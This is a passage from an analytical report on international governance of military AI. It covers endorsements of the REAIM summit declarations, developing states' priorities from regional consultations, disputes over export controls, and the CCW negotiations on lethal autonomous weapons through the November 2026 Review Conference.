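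Just Security reported in July 2026 that the United States had since suspended its work on the declaration. The endorsements presumably still stand, because a political declaration does not lapse when its sponsor stops work on it. But the United States had convened the meeting and co-led the most technical of the groups, so a small state that joined for the expert exchanges may have lost the main benefit of joining.

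### Who endorsed the summit texts

States can endorse a text after a summit closes, so totals depend on the date of the count. The 2023 figures also conflict. Hoekstra (2023) said in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* that more than 60 countries had already endorsed the Call to Action. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. The lower figure seems safer, because RSIS also puts the total at more than 50, and TechSpot's *Over 60 nations agree address concerns over AI* gives "over 60" as the number of countries that attended. According to TechSpot, Israel attended but did not sign, and Ukraine did not attend.

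South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 61 states supported the Blueprint at the closing session in Seoul. Representatives of 96 countries attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, and China was among those that did not sign. Waldersee's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported 35 endorsements on the final day of the A Coruña summit. The most recent total comes from a list of names in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

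| Text | When counted | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action | March 2023 | 57 | Yes | Yes |
| Blueprint for Action | 10 September 2024 | 61 of 96 attending | Yes | No |
| *Pathways to Action* | 5 February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |
| *Pathways to Action* | 26 February 2026 | 40 | No | No |
| *Pathways to Action* | Spain's later list | 45 | No | No |

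The fairest way to compare the last two summits is by support on their closing days, which fell from 61 states to 35. Later endorsements offset part of that drop and suggest that some delegations had no objection to the text but were waiting for approval from their capitals.

Europe dominates the later list. In the table below it includes Armenia, Cyprus, Georgia and Türkiye.

| Region | Number | States on Spain's later list |
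|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Georgia, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| Asia | 5 | Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Africa | 4 | Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Senegal |
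| Latin America | 3 | Chile, Ecuador, Panama |
| North America | 1 | Canada |
| Oceania | 1 | Australia |

Seven of the 45 endorsers are developing states in Africa, Asia or Latin America: Ecuador, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Pakistan, the Philippines and Senegal. Two other endorsers, Chile and Panama, often count as part of the Global South, though the World Bank classes both as high-income. A few European endorsers, such as Albania and Ukraine, are middle-income but rarely describe themselves as developing states. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa are not among the 45.

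### Why support fell in 2026

Several people at the summit told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the war in Ukraine, the regulation of large technology companies, and concern that the United States might annex Greenland.

The list of endorsers gives this explanation some support. Five European Union members did not endorse the text: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. All five are on NATO's eastern flank and have strong reasons to stay close to Washington, and at least three had endorsed the American declaration in 2023. They may have been reluctant to sign a text the United States had declined. But Finland and Norway, which border Russia, endorsed it, as did most of the rest of Europe. Transatlantic tension also does little to explain the absence of Brazil or Indonesia.

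The summit's delay is a weaker explanation. Spain had planned to hold it in the second half of 2025, and RSIS thinks the process lost some momentum because of the wait. The delay may have mattered to governments with only a mild interest in the subject, but it is unlikely to have decided the American position, because the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI in October 2025, when the summit might otherwise have been taking place.

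Yasmin Afina, the UNIDIR researcher, who advised on the A Coruña process, told Waldersee that some were uncomfortable about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described the underlying problem as a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear that they will limit themselves more than their adversaries will.

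This explanation fits the texts, which became more concrete, and it could apply to very different countries. An advanced state may not want to share information about how it oversees its systems. A developing state may lack the staff to keep audit trails or run the tests, and so hesitate to endorse them. This explanation probably accounts for more of the missing endorsements than the delay does, though few governments have publicly given their reasons.

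By contrast, Jin Liang, a reporter for the Communist Party newspaper *Beijing Daily*, argued that China doubted vague terms such as "responsible use" and feared that the framework would entrench Western dominance in technology (summarised in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*). This is a journalist's interpretation, not an official explanation. But China's delegate, Li Chijiang, did tell the summit that weapon systems should always remain under human control, which is a firmer position than the one in the text. The two complaints are compatible, since one government can find a text too detailed about procedure while another finds it too vague about principle.

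Some observers also blame the talks at the United Nations for drawing states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading, because the Netherlands and South Korea, which co-chair REAIM, also sponsored the General Assembly's resolutions on military AI. The two sponsors evidently regarded the tracks as complementary, but other states may not have. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, describe the UN process as more formal and, for states, more inclusive. A foreign ministry with few experts could reasonably save its effort for the UN, where it has a vote.

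Even so, competition from the UN cannot explain the two most important refusals. The United States objects more strongly to a UN role in governing AI than to REAIM, according to Just Security. China signed the Call to Action in 2023 although it recommended working through the UN, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. RSIS is therefore right about the great powers but probably too quick to dismiss the effect of this competition on smaller states.

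### Russia's exclusion and the case for REAIM

Because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the organisers did not invite it. Just Security reports that at the informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, Russia called the REAIM process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. It also reports that Russia did not object to a multilateral dialogue on military AI, provided that the dialogue worked by consensus and involved all the major powers.

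The Netherlands started a process outside the UN to discuss more than autonomous weapons, include companies and researchers, and give states new momentum towards common norms. In The Hague, companies could show their products at a "Responsible Innovation Hub" (Government of the Netherlands, *REAIM 2023 Call to Action*, 2023). Such access would be difficult to arrange in a formal negotiation. The A Coruña text presents REAIM as a place to develop and test ideas that complement other initiatives. At the close of that summit, Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs emphasised its commitment to multilateralism and noted that more than 80 delegations had attended (*Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI*, 2026).

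Russia's complaint has some basis. The hosts settled much of the wording before delegates arrived, and the Netherlands and South Korea then took the subject to the General Assembly, where states outside REAIM were presented with ideas others had already developed. But "impose" is too strong for voluntary texts, and a group of 57 states that included China was hardly narrow. The accusation fits the 2026 list better, since more than two thirds of the states on it are European.

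Russia's preferred remedy would also give it a veto like the one it has used in the CCW, so the organisers have a practical reason to work elsewhere. The drawback is that Russia cannot attend the summits and China did not endorse the last text, even though Brekelmans told Waldersee that the speed of Russian and Chinese development made work on responsible use more urgent.

### The fourth summit in Nairobi

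Kenya will host the next REAIM summit on 14 and 15 April 2027, according to *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, published by its Ministry of Defence in October 2026. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, had announced the plan in June at UNIDIR's conference in Geneva (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). It will be the first REAIM summit in Africa and the first in a developing state, though Kenya had already co-hosted the Seoul summit. By October, Kenya had also held a preparatory event at the UN in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands.

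Thigo said that the summit would focus on putting responsible AI into practice through capacity-building, institutional readiness and international cooperation. RSIS had similarly argued after A Coruña that a fourth summit might need to move away from outcome documents and work on concrete safeguards. Neither Thigo nor the ministry promised another text for states to endorse.

Just Security suggests the organisers start by giving governments in the Global South better access to the people who develop the technology. A meeting in Nairobi could provide that access to African officials who have difficulty travelling to Europe, if the companies also attend.

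## What do developing states want from the rules?

Much of what outsiders know about developing states' wishes comes from two rounds of regional consultations that the REAIM organisers held before the Seoul and A Coruña summits. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR attended all ten meetings and summarised them in *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) and *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026). Participants asked for training and help with testing. Many also wanted both protection from others' military AI and easier access to the technology, two wishes that can conflict.

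### Ten meetings in two years

| Region | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Nairobi, 6 June | Nairobi, 27–28 August |
| Asia (Asia-Pacific in 2025) | Singapore, 27 February | Seoul, 20–21 May |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Santiago, 14 June | New York and online, 8–9 December |
| Middle East and neighbouring regions | Istanbul, 23 May | Islamabad, 17–18 June |
| Europe and North America | Online, 30 May | Geneva and online, 5 June |

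The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, ran a one-day exercise before each of the four in-person meetings in 2024, on problems such as buying surveillance software from abroad. Officials then discussed a common set of questions, including what hindered cooperation in their region and what should come next. Researchers and staff from defence universities and regional bodies also attended. In 2025 UNIDIR added a table-top exercise on buying and using military AI. It held a one-day round table for the region's companies, academics and campaigners after four of the five meetings.

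Afina's summaries are good evidence that governments hold a view but give little indication of how many do. They usually attribute a view to "a number of states", without counting or naming them. The organisers decided whom to invite, and a few governments asked how they had chosen. The regional groups also changed: the Istanbul meeting covered South East Europe, the South Caucasus and Central Asia as well as the Middle East, while the Islamabad meeting covered only West Asia and the Middle East. A shift in emphasis between the two years may therefore reflect a change in who was invited.

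In 2024 Afina found six points on which the regions broadly agreed. They agreed that military AI offers real benefits, that its users must comply with international law and ethics, and that humans must remain accountable. They also agreed that governments should consult companies and experts, hold regional talks and invest in capacity-building. Few governments would dispute these points, so the five areas of disagreement are more informative: local security conditions, legal traditions, the ranking of risks, resources, and the outcome that states wanted from the talks.

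States within each region disagreed about whether new rules were needed and what form they should take. Some wanted a treaty on all military AI, some wanted to deal with autonomous weapons first, and others considered existing law sufficient. African states generally gave priority to a regional instrument, reasoning that a global text would have to stay general. In Istanbul, participants thought a code of conduct could be useful if states could not agree on a treaty. Some Latin American states wanted to stress legal and technical requirements, others wanted to stress the political process, and a third group feared that prohibitions would hamper them in fighting armed groups that already used AI. European and North American governments were just as divided between binding and voluntary rules.

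By 2025 the participants were talking less about principles and more about how to apply them. Most of the states consulted expected to buy military AI from abroad, so they wanted guidance on what to demand from a supplier. Governments also reported more national strategies, and many of the African ones dated from 2024 and 2025. Participants credited the first round of consultations with prompting them, but the continental AI strategy that the African Union adopted in June 2024 may also have prompted some. Many African governments had told the Nairobi meeting that month that they were waiting for it before finishing their own.

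### What the regional texts ask for

Regional conferences have produced firmer demands than the consultations, mostly about autonomous weapons.

| Text or initiative | Where and when | Subject | What it asks for or sets up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belén Communiqué | Costa Rica, February 2023 | Autonomous weapons | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
| CARICOM declaration | Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023 | Autonomous weapons | A binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations |
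| Freetown Communiqué | Sierra Leone, April 2024 | Autonomous weapons | Urgent negotiation of a binding instrument |
| African Union Continental AI Strategy | June 2024 | AI in general | A common basis for national policies |
| Conference of Defense Ministers of the Americas | Argentina, October 2024 | Military AI | A working group on responsible development, use and governance |
| ASEAN defence ministers' joint statement | Early 2025 | AI in defence | Cooperation among South East Asian states |

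Latin American and Caribbean states issued the Belén Communiqué. CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, followed with a declaration for its own members, and West African states met in Freetown. The Belén text calls for a combination of prohibitions and regulations similar to the ICRC's proposal. It also calls for "meaningful human control", a phrase that campaigners and many governments use for a person's real ability to understand and stop an attack.

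The later initiatives cover more of military AI but make more modest demands. Neither the working group in the Americas nor the ASEAN statement, both of which Afina lists among regional efforts, calls for a treaty. This may be because defence ministers led both, whereas foreign ministries and humanitarian groups had more influence over the earlier conferences. The change of subject also matters, because a state can favour a ban on certain weapons and still want its army to use AI for logistics or maritime patrols.

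Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone hosted the three conferences on autonomous weapons, yet none is among the 45 endorsers of the A Coruña text. A government that wants a treaty may see little use in another voluntary document. Some governments may not have had time to approve the text. Several governments said in 2025 that not endorsing a REAIM text did not mean they were unwilling to take part, and some that had not endorsed the Seoul text kept attending the consultations.

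Latin American states had a more specific reason to hold back, related to nuclear weapons. Their region is a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and several told the 2025 consultation that the Seoul text's clause on human control over nuclear decisions could make the weapons seem legitimate. This objection may help explain why the A Coruña text omits the clause. If the organisers dropped it to win Latin American support, they gained little, since only three states from the region endorsed the new text.

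Mexico's 2025 General Assembly resolution avoids the problem by demanding human control over nuclear command systems "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", according to the text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The First Committee adopted it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's campaign newsletter, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. Argentina voted against it, alongside France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so Latin America was not united even on this subject.

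### Foreign operations and armed groups

Small Caribbean states have invited larger powers to help them fight crime. The visiting forces often use AI and, Afina reports, frequently tell the host little about it. If a foreign surveillance system wrongly identified a fishing boat as a smuggler's and a patrol detained the crew, the host government would have to answer to its citizens for a decision whose basis it could not examine. The proposed remedy was a transparency standard for cross-border operations. It need not limit what the technology does, so a major power might find it easier to accept, although intelligence agencies would probably resist disclosing their methods.

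Many of these operations take place outside war. Latin American states therefore stressed human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war, and their regional consultations also covered policing and border security. A text that covered only the battlefield would leave out much of the AI their citizens are likely to encounter.

Armed groups worried participants in every region, though for different reasons. Afina cites an estimate by the Geneva Academy, a law institute, that such groups are involved in more than 30 armed conflicts in Africa. African participants stressed keeping the technology out of these groups' hands and feared lasting harm to local communities and trade. In Istanbul, governments asked how anyone could hold an armed group to account when investigators could not reach the area. In Latin America, the main concern was organised crime, which can use AI for non-weapon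 purposes such as finance and logistics.

Participants in 2025 discussed several ways to slow the spread. A supplier could require an end-user agreement, in which the buyer promises not to pass the product on, or build in a way to trace it. Governments could license systems according to risk. Participants knew that these measures suit large drones better than software that anyone can download. Afina records their concern that restrictions on open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and adapt, would hurt poorer states that cannot afford the alternatives.

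### Data, testing and training

An imported system may have been trained on data that have little to do with the place where it will be used. In 2024, Asian governments wanted thorough acceptance tests before taking delivery of foreign systems, especially for use at sea, where communication links can fail and a vessel may have to operate without instructions. African participants raised the more basic problem that the local data needed to train or test a system may not exist. Disclosure by the supplier would show that these data are missing but would not provide them.

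The 2025 exercise gives a rough idea of what buyers would ask for. Participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. For each system, they voted for three of ten safeguards that UNIDIR had defined in advance. The table shows the percentage of each region's votes that went to each of four safeguards for a commanders' decision-support system.

| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East | Europe and North America |
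|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 16.1 |
| Full access to training data and test records | 17.1 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 3.2 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 0 | 14.7 | 3.2 |
| Audit by an independent third party | 2.3 | 1.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 16.1 |

Every region gave legal reviews a similar share of its votes. Regions differed most on access to the supplier's data and test records, which mattered far more to voters in the four regions with most of the buyers of foreign systems. Europeans and North Americans preferred an outside auditor, perhaps because they have more experience of trusting contractors. But the percentages imply only about nine voters from Latin America and the Caribbean and ten from Europe and North America, against more than 40 from Africa, and a share of 3.2 per cent was a single vote. Company staff and academics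 took part as well as officials. Afina treats the results as indicative and warns against reading them as regional positions.

In the exercise, many participants wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, including retraining the software, but most of them said their countries lacked the staff to do it. A government that took over maintenance without the staff to do it would own a system it could not repair. It could instead pay the supplier to train a local team and transfer the work in stages, though it would depend on the supplier in the meantime.

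That is the practical case for capacity-building, though the term is so broad that participants in 2025 asked what it meant. Their specific proposals included training instructors who could then teach others in their own region, creating a UN-led index to measure what each state lacked, and writing a standard list of what buyers should expect from suppliers. Latin American states had already found the Organization of American States' cybersecurity training useful and wanted it to cover AI. Participants also noted that rich countries were cutting international aid. They did not know which institution would deliver the training, and none of the proposals included a budget.

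Even with better procurement, a government in the Global South may have no effective legal claim against a foreign supplier after an accident if the contract does not settle who is liable once the sale is complete. Participants wanted the contract to assign liability in advance. This is one of the few demands that a state could meet without an international agreement, provided it has enough bargaining power to make the supplier sign.

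### Technology under export controls

Governments use export controls to stop companies from selling sensitive goods abroad without a licence. Developing states fear that these controls will also deny them computer chips and software for ordinary purposes. China has raised this complaint through a recurring UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses in the Context of International Security*. The First Committee's report of November 2024 shows that the subject has its own item on the Assembly's agenda.

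The UN General Assembly's First Committee adopted the latest version of China's resolution on the peaceful use of technology on 31 October 2026, Beijing time. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that the text upholds developing countries' right to use technology peacefully and urges states to avoid restrictions that breach their international obligations. The full Assembly adopted it on 4 December, its fourth such resolution since 2021. *外交部：促进科技和平利用与国际合作是人心所向* (万 and 曹, 2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that China's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the vote showed that a "technological iron curtain" was unpopular.

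Western governments opposed the resolution from the start, and more than 50 states voted against the first version in 2021. They argued that export controls do not prevent legitimate trade, and that the text would weaken the arrangements suppliers use to keep dangerous technology from spreading. AI makes their concern harder to dismiss. Software that finds illegal fishing boats in satellite images can be adapted to find warships, and a supplier can't easily check how the buyer uses it. The resolution covers only peaceful uses, but much of the same technology also has military uses.

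The developing states' complaint is persuasive for the same reason, since an export control aimed at an army can also deprive a hospital or a weather service of technology. In a statement of October 2025, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the resolution urges countries to lift "undue" export controls. Because the word is open to interpretation, each government can regard its own controls as justified. China itself restricts exports of drone parts and rare earths, so a buyer cannot infer what China will sell from its support for the principle.

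China has an obvious interest in the resolution because American controls on advanced chips apply to it too, but others share the demand. In 2024 participants in the consultations said that measures against misuse should not disadvantage states with few resources, and a year later they asked REAIM to examine "responsible transfers of technology". The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for giving states access to technology in exchange for restraint.

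Developing states would probably have to accept such a trade themselves. Governments that want suppliers to trace products and vet buyers, to keep the products from armed groups, are asking for a form of export control. They could reasonably want strict checks on who receives a system and fewer restrictions based on the buyer's country. Suppliers would then need to trust the buyer's police and customs service to prevent leaks, and some of the states that most need the technology are fighting the groups most likely to steal it.

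### India, Pakistan, Brazil and Kenya

At the informal UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, India's ambassador Charanjeet Singh said that responsibility for using force "cannot be transferred to machines" and asked for "equitable access" to AI for developing countries, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. India holds that rules should not stigmatise the technology and that talks on autonomous weapons should respect "operational realities". It also presented its own framework for trustworthy AI in defence as a possible model for others. These positions suggest that India expects to build military AI and does not want others to write the rules for it.

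Pakistan agrees with India about human responsibility but wants more law. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons as early as 2013, and in 2023 it proposed a legal instrument to the CCW's expert group. In May 2025, Pakistan fought a brief conflict with India. At the Islamabad consultation a month later, participants feared that AI could rapidly escalate a conventional clash in South Asia into a nuclear one. That September, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the UN Security Council that AI lowers the threshold for using force and leaves less time for diplomacy. Pakistan also endorsed the A Coruña text, so it evidently considers voluntary principles compatible with a treaty.

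Brazil also wants a binding protocol on autonomous weapons, and a Brazilian diplomat, Flávio Damico, chaired the CCW's expert group in 2022 and 2023. Unlike Pakistan, Brazil has not endorsed the A Coruña text. In 2024 Afina listed Brazil, Chile and Mexico among the states that emphasised legal requirements and technical solutions. Chile did endorse the text, so that emphasis alone cannot explain why Brazil has not.

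Kenya has sought influence mainly by hosting REAIM consultations and summits. Its priorities for the Nairobi summit, which include capacity-building, are less contentious than a treaty or an end to export controls, and this suits a host that needs advanced states and companies to attend. India and Kenya both want developing states to have more say, but India wants REAIM to "reinforce and enrich" the established UN processes, whereas Kenya is putting its effort into REAIM itself.

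### The cost of being heard

Singh warned that the growing number of forums carried a "real risk of fragmentation". Afina's 2024 list of parallel efforts included REAIM, the American declaration, the CCW's expert group, the First Committee, the Security Council, a UN advisory body on AI, NATO's work and the regional communiqués. A small foreign ministry with only one diplomat covering disarmament could not follow them all. Many governments said in 2025 that they would put the UN first when money and staff were short, partly because its rules of procedure are clear.

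Staff shortages also cause problems within governments. Some governments had no ministry with formal responsibility for military AI. In others, the organisers had invited different ministries separately, which caused friction over who should reply. Officials change posts, and their successors may find no record of what the government agreed to at the last summit. States without a national AI policy said they had not endorsed the texts partly because officials had no policy to judge them against.

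The drafting schedule added to these difficulties. A few governments joined online consultations on the Seoul text, but a few others first saw it at the summit. Approval can require several ministries, so those delegations could hardly endorse it on the day. The second Latin American consultation ended only eight weeks before the A Coruña summit. It took place in New York, where many countries already have diplomats at the UN, but defence officials and technical experts from the region would have had to travel or join online.

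The problems with visas and English that hinder experts at the UN also affected the REAIM summits, and participants said that Pacific island states remained underrepresented. Money can solve some of these problems, and in 2006 the parties to the CCW set up a sponsorship programme that helps delegates from poorer states attend its meetings. But paying for travel does not give a ministry a software engineer, and the delegate who travels may be the only person at home who knows the subject.

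Some of the remedies participants proposed in 2025 would cost much less than a training centre. They asked the host to circulate the first draft early and to leave time for national approval. They also wanted glossaries of key terms in several languages and a single international contact point for questions about REAIM. Afina notes that participants also saw a difficulty with wider drafting, since a host that receives too many comments may be unable to reconcile them.

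## Why have UN talks on autonomous weapons produced no treaty?

States have discussed autonomous weapons in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014 and still have no treaty, mainly because any party can block a decision and some of the governments with the strongest armed forces do not want new law. In September 2026 the 128 parties agreed on a definition and a set of draft provisions, but eleven weeks later they could not agree to start negotiating on them.

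### From the first meeting to a draft

Autonomous weapons reached the UN's agenda through its human rights work, in a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, an independent investigator of unlawful killings. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, thought the subject belonged with disarmament. In Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, she recalls repeatedly pressing governments to move it to the First Committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it up in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention was suitable because states can add a protocol to it for each new kind of weapon, but choosing it also gave every party a veto over any later decision.

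The parties held informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2017 they replaced these with the formal Group of Governmental Experts, whose reports also need consensus (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

The group's first notable product was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the parties adopted in 2019. The principles affirm, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. Article 36 (2019), a British group that campaigns on weapons, pointed out that ten of the eleven dated from 2018, so another year of talks had added one paragraph. France and Germany then presented the list as a political declaration, which made limited agreement look more like a finished result.

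In 2023 fourteen states submitted a complete draft treaty called Protocol VI. Nine of them were Latin American, and the others included Nigeria, the Philippines and Sierra Leone (Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). The parties did not use the draft as a basis for negotiation. That November they asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's mandate, its first to last three years, ran until the Review Conference in late 2026, though the parties hoped it would finish by the end of 2025 (Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

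The group met for only ten days a year. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it as delegations commented. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The peace organisation WILPF reports that the number of countries supporting this position passed 70 in March 2026, when a group of African states joined. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among these countries, just over half of the membership.

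Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, was too pessimistic in doubting that the group would reach consensus on its text. Liu also expected that, even with consensus, treaty negotiations might not begin until after 2026.

### The September 2026 definition

The report was still unfinished on the afternoon of Friday 4 September, when the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue while its official date stays the same. The report is therefore dated 4 September, although Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states reached agreement on Saturday.

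Paragraph 25 of the report contains the definition, which diplomats call a "characterization". Aurel Sari quotes and analyses it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*. The table goes through the definition's main phrases in order.

| Phrase | What it covers | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" | Networks as well as single machines | Whether a sensor that only sometimes feeds the weapon is part of it |
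| "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" | Any system that can do all three, whatever its designers intended | How to treat a weapon whose autonomous mode its crew never uses |
| "in a way that results in loss of life" | Systems that can kill | How to treat a weapon aimed at equipment that may have people nearby |
| "without intervention by a human being operating the system" | Systems that need no operator between activation and attack | How small an action by the operator counts as intervention |

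The first phrase was a late change. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), referred to a "functionally integrated" combination, meaning that a component counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that may send data to a missile battery, though the battery can fire without the data. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari is not convinced, because in a modern network the sensor that finds the target may change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, each of those sensors might count as part of the weapon, and a state might have to submit them all to legal review.

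According to a United Nations transcript, the chair read out an interpretation of the paragraph before the group adopted it. Under this interpretation, the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group identified by the people planning the attack. If an officer picks out a particular column of tanks for the weapon to attack, the system apparently falls outside the definition. If the officer tells it to attack any tank in a valley, it falls inside, because the machine selects which tanks to attack. The distinction is sensible, although in a fast battle the column an officer picks out could be whatever the software has just found.

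### The dispute over human control

In den Bosch summarised the rest of the text at a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of an autonomous weapon complies with the law of armed conflict, and sets out how people exercise both. It also requires that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. Other provisions cover accountability and risk reduction from design to deployment.

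This result is less substantial because states disagree about what it means. Just before the adoption, Türkiye told the group, for the record, that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not call for constant direct control during every phase of a weapon's use. It reads "must" in the text as restating whatever obligations each state already has. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Austria wanted humans to remain in control at all times and warned against "a myriad of national approaches", which is close to what Russia was asking for.

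Türkiye and Austria both joined the consensus on the same text, but they might disagree about when a person must be able to intervene. Suppose an armed force launches a drone to search for enemy vehicles for six hours, after an officer has approved the area and the type of target. Under Türkiye's interpretation, that approval could be enough. A government that took Austria's demand literally would want someone to be able to call off the drone in the fifth hour if refugees had started using a road in the area.

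The wording also became weaker. Negotiators had long used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". After the words were reordered, "human" clearly described only the judgement, which leaves room to argue that software may exercise some of the control. In January 2026, participants at an informal consultation noticed that the draft no longer included earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reported that the final text had lost further phrases on human control and protection.

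Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. This is consistent with the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, which includes a revised draft circulated on 3 September, a day before the official adoption. Austria still accepted the resulting report as a solid basis for negotiation. Human Rights Watch did too in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), but regretted that the report did not reflect all the group's progress.

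### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that would prohibit the autonomous weapons states consider unacceptable and regulate all the others. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed a version of this in 2023 and wanted states to conclude the treaty by 2026. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* says his prohibition would cover systems that work without human control or oversight and that nobody can use lawfully.

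A working paper from the ICRC (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. This prohibition, the first tier of the ICRC's proposal, would cover a drone that searches a town for people and fires at anyone whose shape and heat match a stored profile. The same profile may fit a soldier, a farmer carrying a tool on one shoulder, or a fighter who is trying to surrender.

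A warship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would fall in the second tier. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that such older systems cause less concern because the crew are beside the gun, know their surroundings and can switch it off. The target profile is also simple enough for them to know what might set it off. A treaty could require those conditions, for instance by limiting where and for how long the gun operates autonomously. Mobile weapons and swarms that use AI to recognise targets meet few of these conditions, so most of the argument about the second tier would concern them.

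Those who use the shared label disagree about what the first tier should prohibit. Banning only weapons that cannot comply with existing law would change very little, because using them is already unlawful. Even a government opposed to new rules could sign such a ban. The ICRC's prohibition would go further by banning even an autonomous weapon that reliably hit only soldiers, who are lawful targets. The draft before the expert group did not contain this prohibition, so the ICRC presented it as an addition that a future treaty would need.

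### The Review Conference, 16–21 November 2026

At the seventh five-yearly conference of the CCW's parties in Geneva, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol within a year. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

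Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over whether and when the European Union could speak, though observer organisations had long spoken at CCW meetings. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) had predicted the dispute on the eve of the conference, and *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026) reported the delay that evening. The delay used up time that only the treaty's supporters needed.

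Løvold gives the most detailed account of the bargaining, in a publication of an advocacy group that wants a treaty. Much of the bargaining was private, so outsiders cannot check every step, but other reports confirm the outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states backed the one-year deadline. The proposal then changed as follows.

| When | What the parties would have agreed to do |
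|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument presumed to be a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
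| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
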